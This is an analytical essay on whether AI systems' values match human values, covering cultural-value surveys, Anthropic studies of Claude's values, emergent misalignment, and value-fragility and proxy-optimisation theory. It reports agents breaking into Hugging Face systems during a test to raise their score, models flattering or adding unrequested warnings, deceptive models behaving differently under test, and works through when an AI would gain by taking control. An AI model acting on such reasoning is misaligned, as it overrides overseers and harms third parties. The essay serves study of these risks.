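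Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, which is true but could mislead people about individuals. One question asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Millions of people would answer 10, but no country's average can be 10 unless everyone there agrees. A model that gives the same answer every time can therefore easily be more extreme than any country's average. Claude gave the same answer every time to 40 of the 47 questions for which Pourdavood had several usable answers. The correlations are better evidence of a cultural slant, although Pourdavood chose divisive questions, which probably makes countries look more different than they would on questions about, say, the importance of family.

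Pourdavood also turned the questions into requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family says that his son has just come out as gay and asks what he should do. Adding a sentence about where the user lived changed Claude's tone a little, but had no detectable effect on the values behind its advice in any of 12 countries. Claude Sonnet 4 scored its own answers, but a human coder who checked 40 of them agreed closely with the scores. A gay teenager in Egypt may be very glad that the advice stays the same. But this result falls short if a company wanted its model to reflect the values of each user's society. A company with a different aim should say whose values it chose.

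Chinese models also lean towards American values, according to *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), so a model's country of origin does not determine its values. Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, compared GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama on 260 World Values Survey questions and found that answers clustered by the language of the question more than by the model. But asking in a given language does not necessarily bring a model's answers closer to those of its speakers. In experiments by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing only the language moved the answers of three of the four models slightly further from those of the people interviewed in it.

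When researchers ask models to represent many countries, the models can also understate the differences between those countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' depictions of different countries clustered near the middle of nearly every scale, far from the human data. A model can therefore match the human average reasonably well while representing almost no particular group accurately.

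### Values in ordinary conversations

People are more likely to ask an assistant whether to leave their husband than to ask it to rate how justifiable divorce is, and the answer may convey values that a survey would miss. In 2025, Anthropic analysed 700,000 conversations with Claude and identified more than 3,000 values in its responses. VentureBeat reported that Claude largely upheld the company's aim of being helpful, honest and harmless, with some concerning edge cases.

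A follow-up in July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, grouped these values into 339 broader ones. A Claude model then labelled each value as present or absent in 309,815 conversations in which someone had asked for something subjective. The sample covered three versions of Claude and 20 languages in equal shares. A statistical technique looked for values that tend to appear together, and produced four axes:

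- Deference or caution: going along with what the user wants, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the user, or insisting on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a confident and polished result.

Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution and often warned people about risks they hadn't asked about. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference and warmth, and was more likely to praise the user's ideas. But the average differences were small. On the axis between caution and deference, Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If conversations with each model follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with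 Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. Some of this variation may be what users want, since norms of politeness differ between languages, and some may come from having less training data in certain languages. Anthropic says it did not deliberately choose these differences and does not know how much of the variation is desirable. It had already reported differences between languages in what Claude knows and how it handles sensitive requests in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

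The four axes account for only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Two conversations in the same place on all four axes could therefore still differ a great deal, including in ways that matter to the people involved. The 15% figure doesn't measure how much Claude's values overlap with anyone's.

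The Decoder also points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did the labelling, was one of the models under study. If Claude tends to mistake flattery for warmth, it may make the same mistake as a labeller. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out remaining bias. The resulting profiles match Anthropic's descriptions of its models, which is encouraging but not independent confirmation.

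The study's main limitation is that it compares versions of Claude only with each other. It didn't measure what users valued on reflection or whether the advice served them well, so it can reveal unexpected variation but not how far any version is from human values. This kind of monitoring would still be useful to a developer, who could investigate if a new version suddenly became much more deferential, before millions of people received bad advice in an agreeable tone.

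Conversations with real users also differ in ways that statistics cannot fully remove. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers avoided this problem by giving the same requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between values, such as honesty and kindness when someone asks for an opinion. The models' responses diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. When two models make opposite choices for the same person, at most one of them can be doing what that person wants. But the disagreement doesn't show which one, and models that agree could all be wrong.

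### Narrow training and broad misconduct

The values a model expresses in conversation might still have little effect on what it does. One way to test how robust those values are is to train the model on a narrow task and see what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant inserting security flaws into code without telling the user. None of the examples mentioned violence or power over people. Yet when they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

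Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, so fine-tuning on code alone was not the cause. It also did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class, which fits Marks and colleagues' account of learned characters.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes several follow-ups. Bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports have the same effect as insecure code, and the effect appears in three other model families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). A very small adjustment can be enough. Unlike a jailbroken model, which someone has tricked into obeying harmful requests, a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse them. It might therefore pass a safety test that consisted entirely of such requests.

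These experiments show that training a model in one area can affect its conduct in others, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to give bolder investment advice should check far more than its investment advice. They do not show how often ordinary models behave badly, because the researchers deliberately made the models worse. Transformer reports that many early demonstrations of misalignment come from research of this kind. Many of the harmful answers, such as talk of enslaving humanity, were also alarming statements rather than attempts to act.

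Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned on a broad range of questions, but much more on some than on others. The model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards, which may eventually help developers find weak points before a model fails. Because misalignment varies between questions, the rate of bad answers depends on which questions are asked, and the 20% figure applies only to those eight.

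Models have also misbehaved when researchers had not trained them to. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the test would score them. If so, they need not have been hostile to people or wanted power. Their apparent aim was close to doing well on the task, which training rewards, and respect for other people's property did not stop them from breaking in.

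Any account of the agents' motives is inferred from what they did and wrote, and their own explanations may be inaccurate. The incident also happened during a hacking test, where breaking into systems was part of the assignment, so it provides little evidence of how often an assistant would do so during ordinary tasks. But it does show that capable agents can cause harm outside a test even if their only objective is a good score. It demonstrates a gap more directly than any survey, because people outside the test had to deal with the results.

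### Repairing known faults

A gap matters less if developers can find it and close it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence that they can. In its experiments, AI systems acted as alignment researchers, proposing training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and susceptibility to jailbreaks, while largely preserving the model's general abilities. Public tests already exist for these failures, so the systems could check whether their ideas worked.

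Their best methods significantly reduced all ten. The improvements carried over to a test the automated researchers had not used, to longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This matters because a method might only teach a model to pass one particular test. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop a method for the same tests, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the automated researchers human ideas to start from did not help.

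The contest wasn't quite even, because the people had to produce their methods in one shot, while automated researchers do best when they can try many ideas and keep what works. But a developer with a faulty model cares more about whether it can be fixed than about who won. The result also weakens the claim that training can only hide misalignment, because the improvements held up across several changes of test.

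The result is limited to well-characterised failures, as the title indicates. People had already noticed that models flatter them, decided that this was bad and built a way to measure it. There is no such benchmark for a value that nobody has thought to mention. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, such as judging whether the evidence for a system's safety is convincing. AI systems doing this work could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, even if they are not trying to sabotage anything. Developers would then be confident in a system that was still misaligned. This is a serious objection to handing the whole problem to AI, but a much weaker objection to using AI to reduce a fault that people can measure.

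Some researchers have become more hopeful as developers have corrected their models. Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer, finds the problem less difficult than people had feared because developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. These are informed judgements, not measurements, and Garriga-Alonso's depends on failures remaining visible and survivable.

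### Rare failures and higher stakes

A good average can hide failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Suppose a developer tests 3,000 conversations and finds no serious failure. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of this result would be about 5%, because 0.999<sup>3,000</sup> is about 0.05. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. But if people have a million similar conversations a day, a rate just below that would still produce almost 1,000 failures daily. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the developer would need about three million tests without a serious failure.

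This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of what people will ask. Two assistants could each give harmful advice in 1% of conversations, one because it makes mistakes at random and the other because it is always wrong about a rare medical condition but otherwise reliable. They have the same average, but a patient with that condition could not get good advice from the second assistant however often they asked. The unevenness that Zhang and colleagues found suggests that such failures are a realistic concern. Testers are more likely to find them by deliberately searching for weak points than by adding more ordinary conversations. How much damage a rare failure does depends on what the system can do.

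High-stakes situations are even harder to test. Developers cannot give a model real control of a power grid to see whether it behaves, so they use simulations. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently outside it. Even a model that behaves consistently in every test may face something entirely new once it has more power. Amodei, quoted by Transformer, expects problems especially when systems become more powerful than people, because they will then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, says that current methods for overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

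Good results in today's tests are still evidence about such a system, just as a nurse's record on an ordinary ward is evidence of how she will perform in a disaster. They are better evidence if the model's task conflicted with other people's interests and the model could gain by cheating. A survey in which Claude's answers resemble those of Germans meets neither condition, but the Hugging Face incident met both, and the agents there put their score ahead of other people's interests.

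## The claim that human value is fragile

Most of the measured differences between models' values and people's seem tolerable in an assistant that its developer can correct. Yudkowsky argued in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a system powerful enough to shape the whole future would leave much less room for error. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits human morality in reliable detail.

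He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose life stories he could never understand. But he thought such a civilisation would come about only if something steered towards it. The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't have it.

Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. Human value has many parts.
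2. Omitting or changing just one part can make the world that best satisfies the altered values nearly worthless to people.
3. An AI's values will differ from human values in some such way.
4. The AI will optimise hard for its own values, and nobody will correct it.

The essay mainly defends the first two claims. Someone could accept both and still expect AI to go well, because developers might get the important parts right or keep the ability to fix mistakes.

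### Futures with one value missing

Yudkowsky's best-known example is a mind with almost all of human morality but no boredom. It would find the single best experience available and replay it forever. A second mind values the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It would feel that it had helped a friend or found the perfect lover, without doing either. A third has every human value except the wish for someone to experience things. It might make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this third mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

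Whether one omission ruins everything depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose people care about ten features of a future, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth is worth 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. Consciousness seems to work like a multiplied score, since friendship and music are worth little if nobody experiences them. Humour seems closer to an averaged one, because a world without jokes would be poorer but hardly worthless. Yudkowsky has compared getting 90% of a goal right to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number, which does not reach someone 90% similar to him. The comparison fits features like consciousness, but not features like humour.

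He does not claim that every omission would be fatal, only that more than one would. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would put at the top of a list, though he calls making such a list a fool's errand. He thinks losing any of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but that people might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved just these few. This is more hopeful than the slogan "value is fragile", because it suggests that a good future needs certain essentials rather than a perfect copy of human values.

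Yudkowsky argues that a mind without human boredom would explore only for as long as exploring was useful. He is replying to people who doubt that boredom could go missing, since any intelligent mind has to try new things in order to learn. Suppose a machine's goal is to hear the best possible song each day for a million days. It might try a different song on each of the first 1,000 days and then play the best one for the other 999,000, which would not be a mistake by its own standard. New songs might give it a reason to resume the search, but it would never change songs just for variety.

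Not all values are fragile. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, gives the example of an agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist and so would be satisfied by a paperclip maximiser. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might likewise accept a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks. The second premise therefore applies to people who want the future to contain good things as well as to lack bad ones, which is most people.

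### Learned values and generated faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace objects that Yudkowsky's examples remove an entire value, so they don't show what happens when every value is present but slightly off. She thinks slightly-off values are the more likely result of training a system on a lot of human data.

Grace compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, so by Yudkowsky's reasoning human faces are fragile too. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't usually leave out the nose. Almost none of the portraits on a website of machine-generated faces had strange features, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, much as an adult writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace guesses that writing values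 down was closer to how people expected to build AI in 2009.

Grace also says she can't describe a slight error in values that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give a little too much weight to satisfaction compared with joy, but it isn't obvious why either would be a disaster. Even if the ten features in the earlier example multiply, getting each one 99% right preserves about 90% of the value. But getting each one 90% right preserves only about 35%, so small errors in every feature can still compound into a large loss. Grace accepts that we don't know how close is close enough.

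Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares replied "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A face generator produces typical faces, like those in its training photographs, whereas an optimiser looks for whatever gets the highest score. If someone searches all possible images for the one that a face detector rates most face-like, the result may look nothing like a face, just as adding a faint pattern to a picture of a panda could make a network classify it as a gibbon. An AI that searches all possible plans for the one its learned values rate highest might similarly find a plan whose high rating is wrong.

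Grace and Soares describe different ways of using what a system has learned. If the household assistant proposes the kind of plan a sensible person would make, it resembles the face generator, and Grace's evidence is reassuring. If it searches a vast number of plans for the highest score, the generator's success is much weaker evidence. Mathematical results on slightly inaccurate objectives also depend on whether the errors stay small in the unusual situations such a search would find.

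Grace herself points out another exception. Training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to pursue its own. Its own values could be almost anything, no matter how closely it had imitated the intended ones.

### A measure of sensitivity

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, responded to an earlier version of Grace's objection by arguing that the question of whether value is fragile is too imprecise to settle. Fragility is how much worse the final outcome becomes, by human standards, when some starting condition changes. That depends on which changes a person considers and on what happens afterwards, which Turner calls the dynamics. Similarly, a wine glass is fragile if someone drops it on a stone floor but not on a pillow.

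Suppose the household assistant gives no weight to variety in meals. If it only suggests menus, the family may get lentil soup three nights in a row before someone complains and changes the settings. If an assistant with the same fault controls the world's farms and nobody can change its settings, people could be eating lentil soup for centuries.

How much harm an error in a system's values does also depends on how the system chooses its plans. Turner's example of a milder optimiser is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the highest-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and a terrible one gets the top score because of an error in the system's values. A maximiser always chooses the terrible plan, while a quantiliser with the same values that picks at random from the top 1%, or 10,000 plans, chooses it on average once in 10,000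 times.

Whether values are only "slightly wrong" also depends on how the difference is measured. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in the same discussion that two sets of values may be close in human terms but far apart in a machine's internal representation. Conversely, changing a plus to a minus is a tiny edit to a computer program, but it can turn a goal into its opposite.

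Turner's point explains much of the disagreement. Someone who expects a single maximiser to take over suddenly will call value fragile, while someone who expects many AI systems to spread gradually, with people correcting them as they go, will say it isn't. The two may agree completely about human values. Turner still thinks the original claim has some substance. Making the world good for people takes resources, and most other goals would use those resources differently, so a good future needs something that steers towards it. That could be a well-aligned AI, or people using AI systems that remain under their control.

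### How severe the misalignment would have to be

The third premise needs more support than the claim that training is imperfect. A system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to disempower anyone. Thorstad describes two much more serious kinds of misalignment. Catastrophic underweighting means an agent treats some form of human disempowerment as significantly less bad than it should. Rapid swamping means an agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering people.

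To see how swamping works, suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as −1,000 and each additional unit of its own goal as +1. The table shows its total score for disempowering people, relative to leaving them in charge. In the last column, the goal contributes at most 500 to the total.

| Units gained by disempowering people | Score without a cap | Score with a cap of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −900 | −900 |
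| 1,000 | 0 | −500 |
| 5,000 | +4,000 | −500 |

Without a cap, the agent breaks even at 1,000 units, and any more outweigh its concern for people. The cap keeps the total at or below −500. But a cap helps only if it is lower than the penalty, so a cap of 500 would not protect people if the agent counted disempowerment as −400.

If people think that disempowerment deserves −1,000,000 on the same scale, the agent is also a case of catastrophic underweighting. Correcting the penalty doesn't rule out swamping, because an agent with the right penalty and no cap would still disempower people once doing so gained it more than a million units. In each case, the penalty is weighed against the extra units the agent would get by disempowering people. If the first agent could get 600 units while people stayed in charge and 1,400 by removing them, it would gain only 800, which is too little to outweigh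 a penalty of 1,000.

Thorstad argues that existing examples of faulty training fall far short of showing misalignment this severe. In one of them, an agent rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. The reward was clearly bad, but the agent had no concept of human control of the world, so its behavior doesn't show how it would weigh that control against tomatoes. Thorstad concludes that people who expect a catastrophe need to argue that such faults will become much worse in more capable systems.

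He is right that the tomato example doesn't provide that argument. But severe misalignment can arise without a bizarre goal or a major fault in training. If an agent wants to cure disease and values the billionth cure as much as the first, the total value it places on cures will eventually outweigh any fixed penalty, given enough opportunities. So it matters a great deal whether trained systems acquire goals whose value adds up without limit, and there is little evidence either way. People mostly don't have such goals. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his aims, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

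### Hard optimisation and correction

The fourth premise requires a system to push very hard towards the states it values. Grace doubts that useful systems have to work this way. She imagines a household robot that runs on an enormous number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could keep the house tidy without looking for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become a more consistent maximiser. Users may prefer such systems, just as employers, Grace notes, often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Customers also have a reason to buy other kinds of system if maximisers tend to have terrible side effects.

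This is some reason for optimism about products whose faults annoy the people who pay for them. It is less convincing when the faults mainly harm other people. A trading system that maximises profits at the expense of strangers may suit its owner well, and Grace herself expects developers to build systems that are more goal-directed than would be best for society.

Carlsmith similarly questions whether the paperclip maximiser is a good model. The maximiser has only one goal, values each new paperclip as much as the last and cares about the distant future as much as about today. A real system might instead try to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a slightly odd idea of what these words mean. Under ordinary conditions it would mostly behave like a system that understood them correctly. Extreme optimisation could change this by finding unusual cases in which acting on the system's idea of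 honesty differs greatly from acting on ours. How extreme the optimisation would have to be is an open question.

Even hard optimisation may do limited harm if people can correct the system in time. In her earlier version of the argument, Grace presented this as a race between the growth of AI's influence and the speed of correction. Suppose the harm a system does each year is proportional to its influence multiplied by the error in its values. If its influence doubles every year and developers halve the error every year, the annual harm stays constant. If they halve the error every six months, the annual harm halves each year. But if the system gains enough power to prevent further corrections, the remaining error becomes permanent.

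### When fragility gives an AI a reason to take control

An AI could gain that kind of power by taking control from people, and Carlsmith asks how fragility affects its reasons to try. If taking over is extremely easy, the effect may be small. Suppose a world run by people would give an AI 99% of what it wants. If it could take control with almost no risk, and without doing anything it objects to, the remaining 1% might be reason enough. Even an AI with excellent values might take over for a small improvement, unless it also valued people's right to govern themselves. When takeover is this easy, fragility helps explain why people would dislike what the AI did afterwards, but it isn't needed to explain why the AI took over.

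Fragility matters more when an attempt could fail. It works in both directions, so a future that people had optimised for their own values might be nearly worthless to an AI with slightly different ones. The same reasoning could set people with different values against each other. Suppose an AI would get 100 units from a successful takeover, nothing from a failed one and V units from a world that people control. If its chance of success is p, it has a reason to try when

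$$100p > V$$

If V is 5, a 6% chance of success is enough, but if V is 90, the AI needs a chance above 90%. Objections to the methods also raise the required chance. If the AI counts the necessary lying and violence as a loss of 20 units whether or not it succeeds, it needs a chance above 25% when V is 5.

Bounded values can make V much higher. Carlsmith considers an AI that gets 99% of its available utility from a very small amount of resources and needs whole galaxies only for the last 1%. People could easily give it those few resources, and it would then have little to gain from a risky attempt to take control. An AI that cares mainly about finishing its present task, or about doing what people ask, may also have little use for control of the distant future.

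Sharing power can also weaken the incentive. If ten AIs with different goals had to take over together and split the gains equally, success might be worth only 10 units to each instead of 100. With V at 5, each would need a 50% chance of success. People could also promise to share power with AI systems. If a promised fifth of the available resources raised V to 20, a single AI that could keep everything it won would need a chance above 20%. But the AI would have to believe that people would keep the promise once they no longer needed its cooperation, so Carlsmith stresses that such commitments must be credible.

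None of this makes a takeover by many AIs better for people. If each AI optimised its own portion of the universe, some regions might end up full of paperclips and others full of staples or thumbtacks. Carlsmith notes that people often expect a balance of power to produce something better, but he has not found a compelling explanation of why it would.

### Near misses

The future Yudkowsky warns of has almost nothing good in it. Some writers whose priority is preventing suffering worry about a worse outcome, which they call a near miss, where an AI whose values are almost right might create enormous numbers of people or animals with terrible lives. A paperclip maximiser would not value such creatures for their own sake, so trying to give AI human values and narrowly failing could be worse than not trying.

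In one version, developers give an AI an accurate description of everything people value, but a sign error makes it minimise the total instead of maximising it. A more accurate description would then produce a worse result. In another, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it might create vast numbers of creatures with severe depression or anxiety.

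People sometimes cause smaller near misses too. Some Buddhists buy captive birds to set them free, and hunters have responded by trapping birds to sell to them, sometimes recapturing ones already released. This trade exists because the buyers care about birds.

The worry about AI depends on several assumptions. The system has to understand enough about people to preserve or create minds, but not enough to give them tolerable lives. It also has to be powerful enough to do this on a huge scale, with nobody able to stop it. Finally, a universe full of miserable creatures has to be worse than an empty one. Many people would accept this, but not every theory of value implies it.

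Critics reply that a failed attempt would more probably leave no people. The concept of a person is complicated, so something else could easily satisfy a flawed objective better than people would, such as a machine that keeps setting its own reward to the maximum. A partial match might also protect people from the worst outcomes. An AI that had learned most human values would probably have learned that people hate agony, while a paperclip maximiser would simulate people in pain if that helped it make paperclips. Developers should also be able to catch a simple sign error in testing, because the system would give appalling advice from the start.

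The remaining risk depends on both how likely a near miss is and how bad it would be. Suppose a good future is worth 100 and an empty one 0, and that an attempt at alignment has a 60% chance of success, a 39% chance of an empty future and a 1% chance of a near miss. If the near miss is worth −1,000, the attempt has an expected value of 60 − 10 = 50, which is better than an empty future. If the near miss is worth −10,000, the expected value is 60 − 100 = −40, which is worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small changes to them can reverse the answer. Because of this uncertainty, the possibility of a near miss is a weak reason to stop trying to give AI human values. It is still a good reason to look especially hard for errors that would cause suffering.

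## When some human values are left out of the objective

The minds in Yudkowsky's essay, each missing one human value, are thought experiments. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same situation mathematically, so that we can work out when leaving a value out of an objective does harm.

### A world with limited resources

The model describes a state of the world, s, by n features, each of which is a number. One feature might be a person's well-being and another the amount of beauty in the world. The model has four other parts:

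- The true utility, U(s), measures how good the state is by people's own standards. It depends on all n features and rises whenever one of them rises and the rest stay the same.
- The proxy depends on only k of the features, where k is less than n, and rises with each of them. This makes it a subset proxy.
- The cost, C(s), also rises with every feature. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, so at some point more of one feature means less of another.
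- Each feature i has a lower bound, b<sub>i</sub>, which it cannot fall below.

An agent starts from the present state and changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can be. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how the agent does this, so their main results apply to any algorithm that reaches this maximum. Tradeoff proxies need a separate analysis because they depend on every feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can also be catastrophic.

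Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, so the true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

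Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and nothing can go below zero. The total is 16. Because some attention is unused, the system can raise revenue and engagement to about 3.7 each without affecting the other two, which brings the total to 19.5. Raising them further reduces diversity and well-being. The total still rises at first, reaching 20 if all four features meet at 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which gives a total of 14.1, less than at the start.

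### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lower bound. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum but community well-being, which the proxy omits, is still above its minimum. The agent could lower well-being slightly, which would free resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to raise revenue, which would raise the proxy. This contradicts the assumption that the proxy was at its maximum.

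The agent in this proof lowers well-being only because doing so frees resources for something else. A referee quoted in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) commented that the result depends heavily on the assumption that everything strictly increases. An omitted feature may be safe if it uses nothing the agent needs, or if it helps to raise the proxy. For example, an assistant that maximises the grandmother's step count has a reason to keep her cheerful if she walks more when she is happy, but only until it finds a way to get steps that uses fewer resources.

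The theorem also describes only where optimisation ends, not how long the agent takes to get there, and an agent with little influence may never get there. Another referee objected that the model assumes an AI that can perform arbitrary tasks, which no system could do at the time. The objection has weakened as developers have given agents more tools, but it still applies to an assistant that can only suggest recipes.

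### When the minimum is worse than the start

Driving a feature to its minimum isn't necessarily bad overall, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with a world that has only two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true utility is x + y, neither feature can go below zero, and the resource limit is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of a feature therefore requires twice the resources of the one before. The best possible state has equal amounts of both, about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Suppose beauty is too hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone. The table shows one route the agent could take from (3, 3).

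| Happiness (the proxy) | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses spare resources and makes the world better. After that, happiness rises only if beauty falls, and each unit of beauty given up adds less happiness than the one before. The agent still gives up the last unit, because doing so raises happiness from 4.17 to 4.25, a gain of only 0.08.

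Maximising the proxy from (3, 3) lowers the true utility from 6 to 4.25. Maximising it from (2, 2), where the true utility is 4, leads to the same end state, which is a gain of 0.25. The same incomplete objective can therefore harm a world already doing fairly well and slightly help one that is worse off.

Researchers have seen a similar rise and fall when optimising a language model's answers against a learned score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests that the score may work well for familiar answers but fail for unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the score might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The paper compares this to a proxy that omits relevant features, but the resemblance is partial because a learned score can also be wrong about features it includes.

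### The compactness condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for harm without limit. For every number u, the set

$$\{s \in \mathbb{R}^n : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, meaning that it contains its own boundary and doesn't go on forever in any direction. In other words, whatever standard u people choose, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. The set ignores the lower bounds on the features.

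If this condition holds, then for any standard u, any subset proxy and any omitted feature, maximising the proxy will eventually bring the true utility down to u or less, provided that feature's lower bound is low enough. If the condition fails, there is at least one subset proxy and one standard for which no such guarantee exists.

Neth's example meets the condition. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the agent gives up. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of stopping at zero, the world's utility would end up at about −5.7, and if beauty could fall to −100, at about −95.7.

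Neth also gives an example that doesn't meet the compactness condition. Suppose the limit is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. For each unit of x the agent gives up, it can gain a unit of y, which people value twice as much. If neither feature can go below zero, the agent ends at (0, 5), the best possible state, with a utility of 10. Leaving x out of the proxy does no harm here, even though people care about it. Compactness tends to hold when additional amounts of a feature become less valuable or take more resources to produce, which is true of many things people want.

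### Neth's criticisms

Neth's first criticism is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. Starting from (2, 2), maximising happiness leaves the world slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. Beauty's lower bound would have to be below about −0.26 to turn the gain into a loss. The theorem doesn't establish whether real lower bounds are that low, so it cannot show that optimising an incomplete objective will make things worse.

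His second criticism is that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than −100, then every possible state meets the standard u = −100, including states in which some features have fallen without end. The set is therefore not compact. But an incomplete objective can obviously do harm even if the harm has a limit. Neth replaces x + y with

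$$\sigma(x + y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. This changes the numbers but not which states are better than others. Maximising happiness from (3, 3) still makes the world worse, although compactness now fails.

Both criticisms are correct, but the second doesn't make the theorem false. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when utility can fall without limit, which is impossible if utility has a lower bound. That question is too narrow for judging real risks, because even on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest score could mean human extinction.

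Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, show that catastrophe is possible even when utility is bounded. In their model, the true value of an outcome lies between −1 and 1, and a very capable agent maximises a fixed proxy for that value. Under their conditions, the agent does much worse than one that acts at random, unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about what they want. A random agent achieves little but lacks the skill to do great damage. Their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, which makes the designers' task much harder than it would be if the agent could generalise. An extension allows generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups.

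### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. The first, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted feature is above its minimum in every possible state where true utility is highest. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot lead to any of these states. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. A good settlement would probably give something to at least one of the people the proxy fails to represent.

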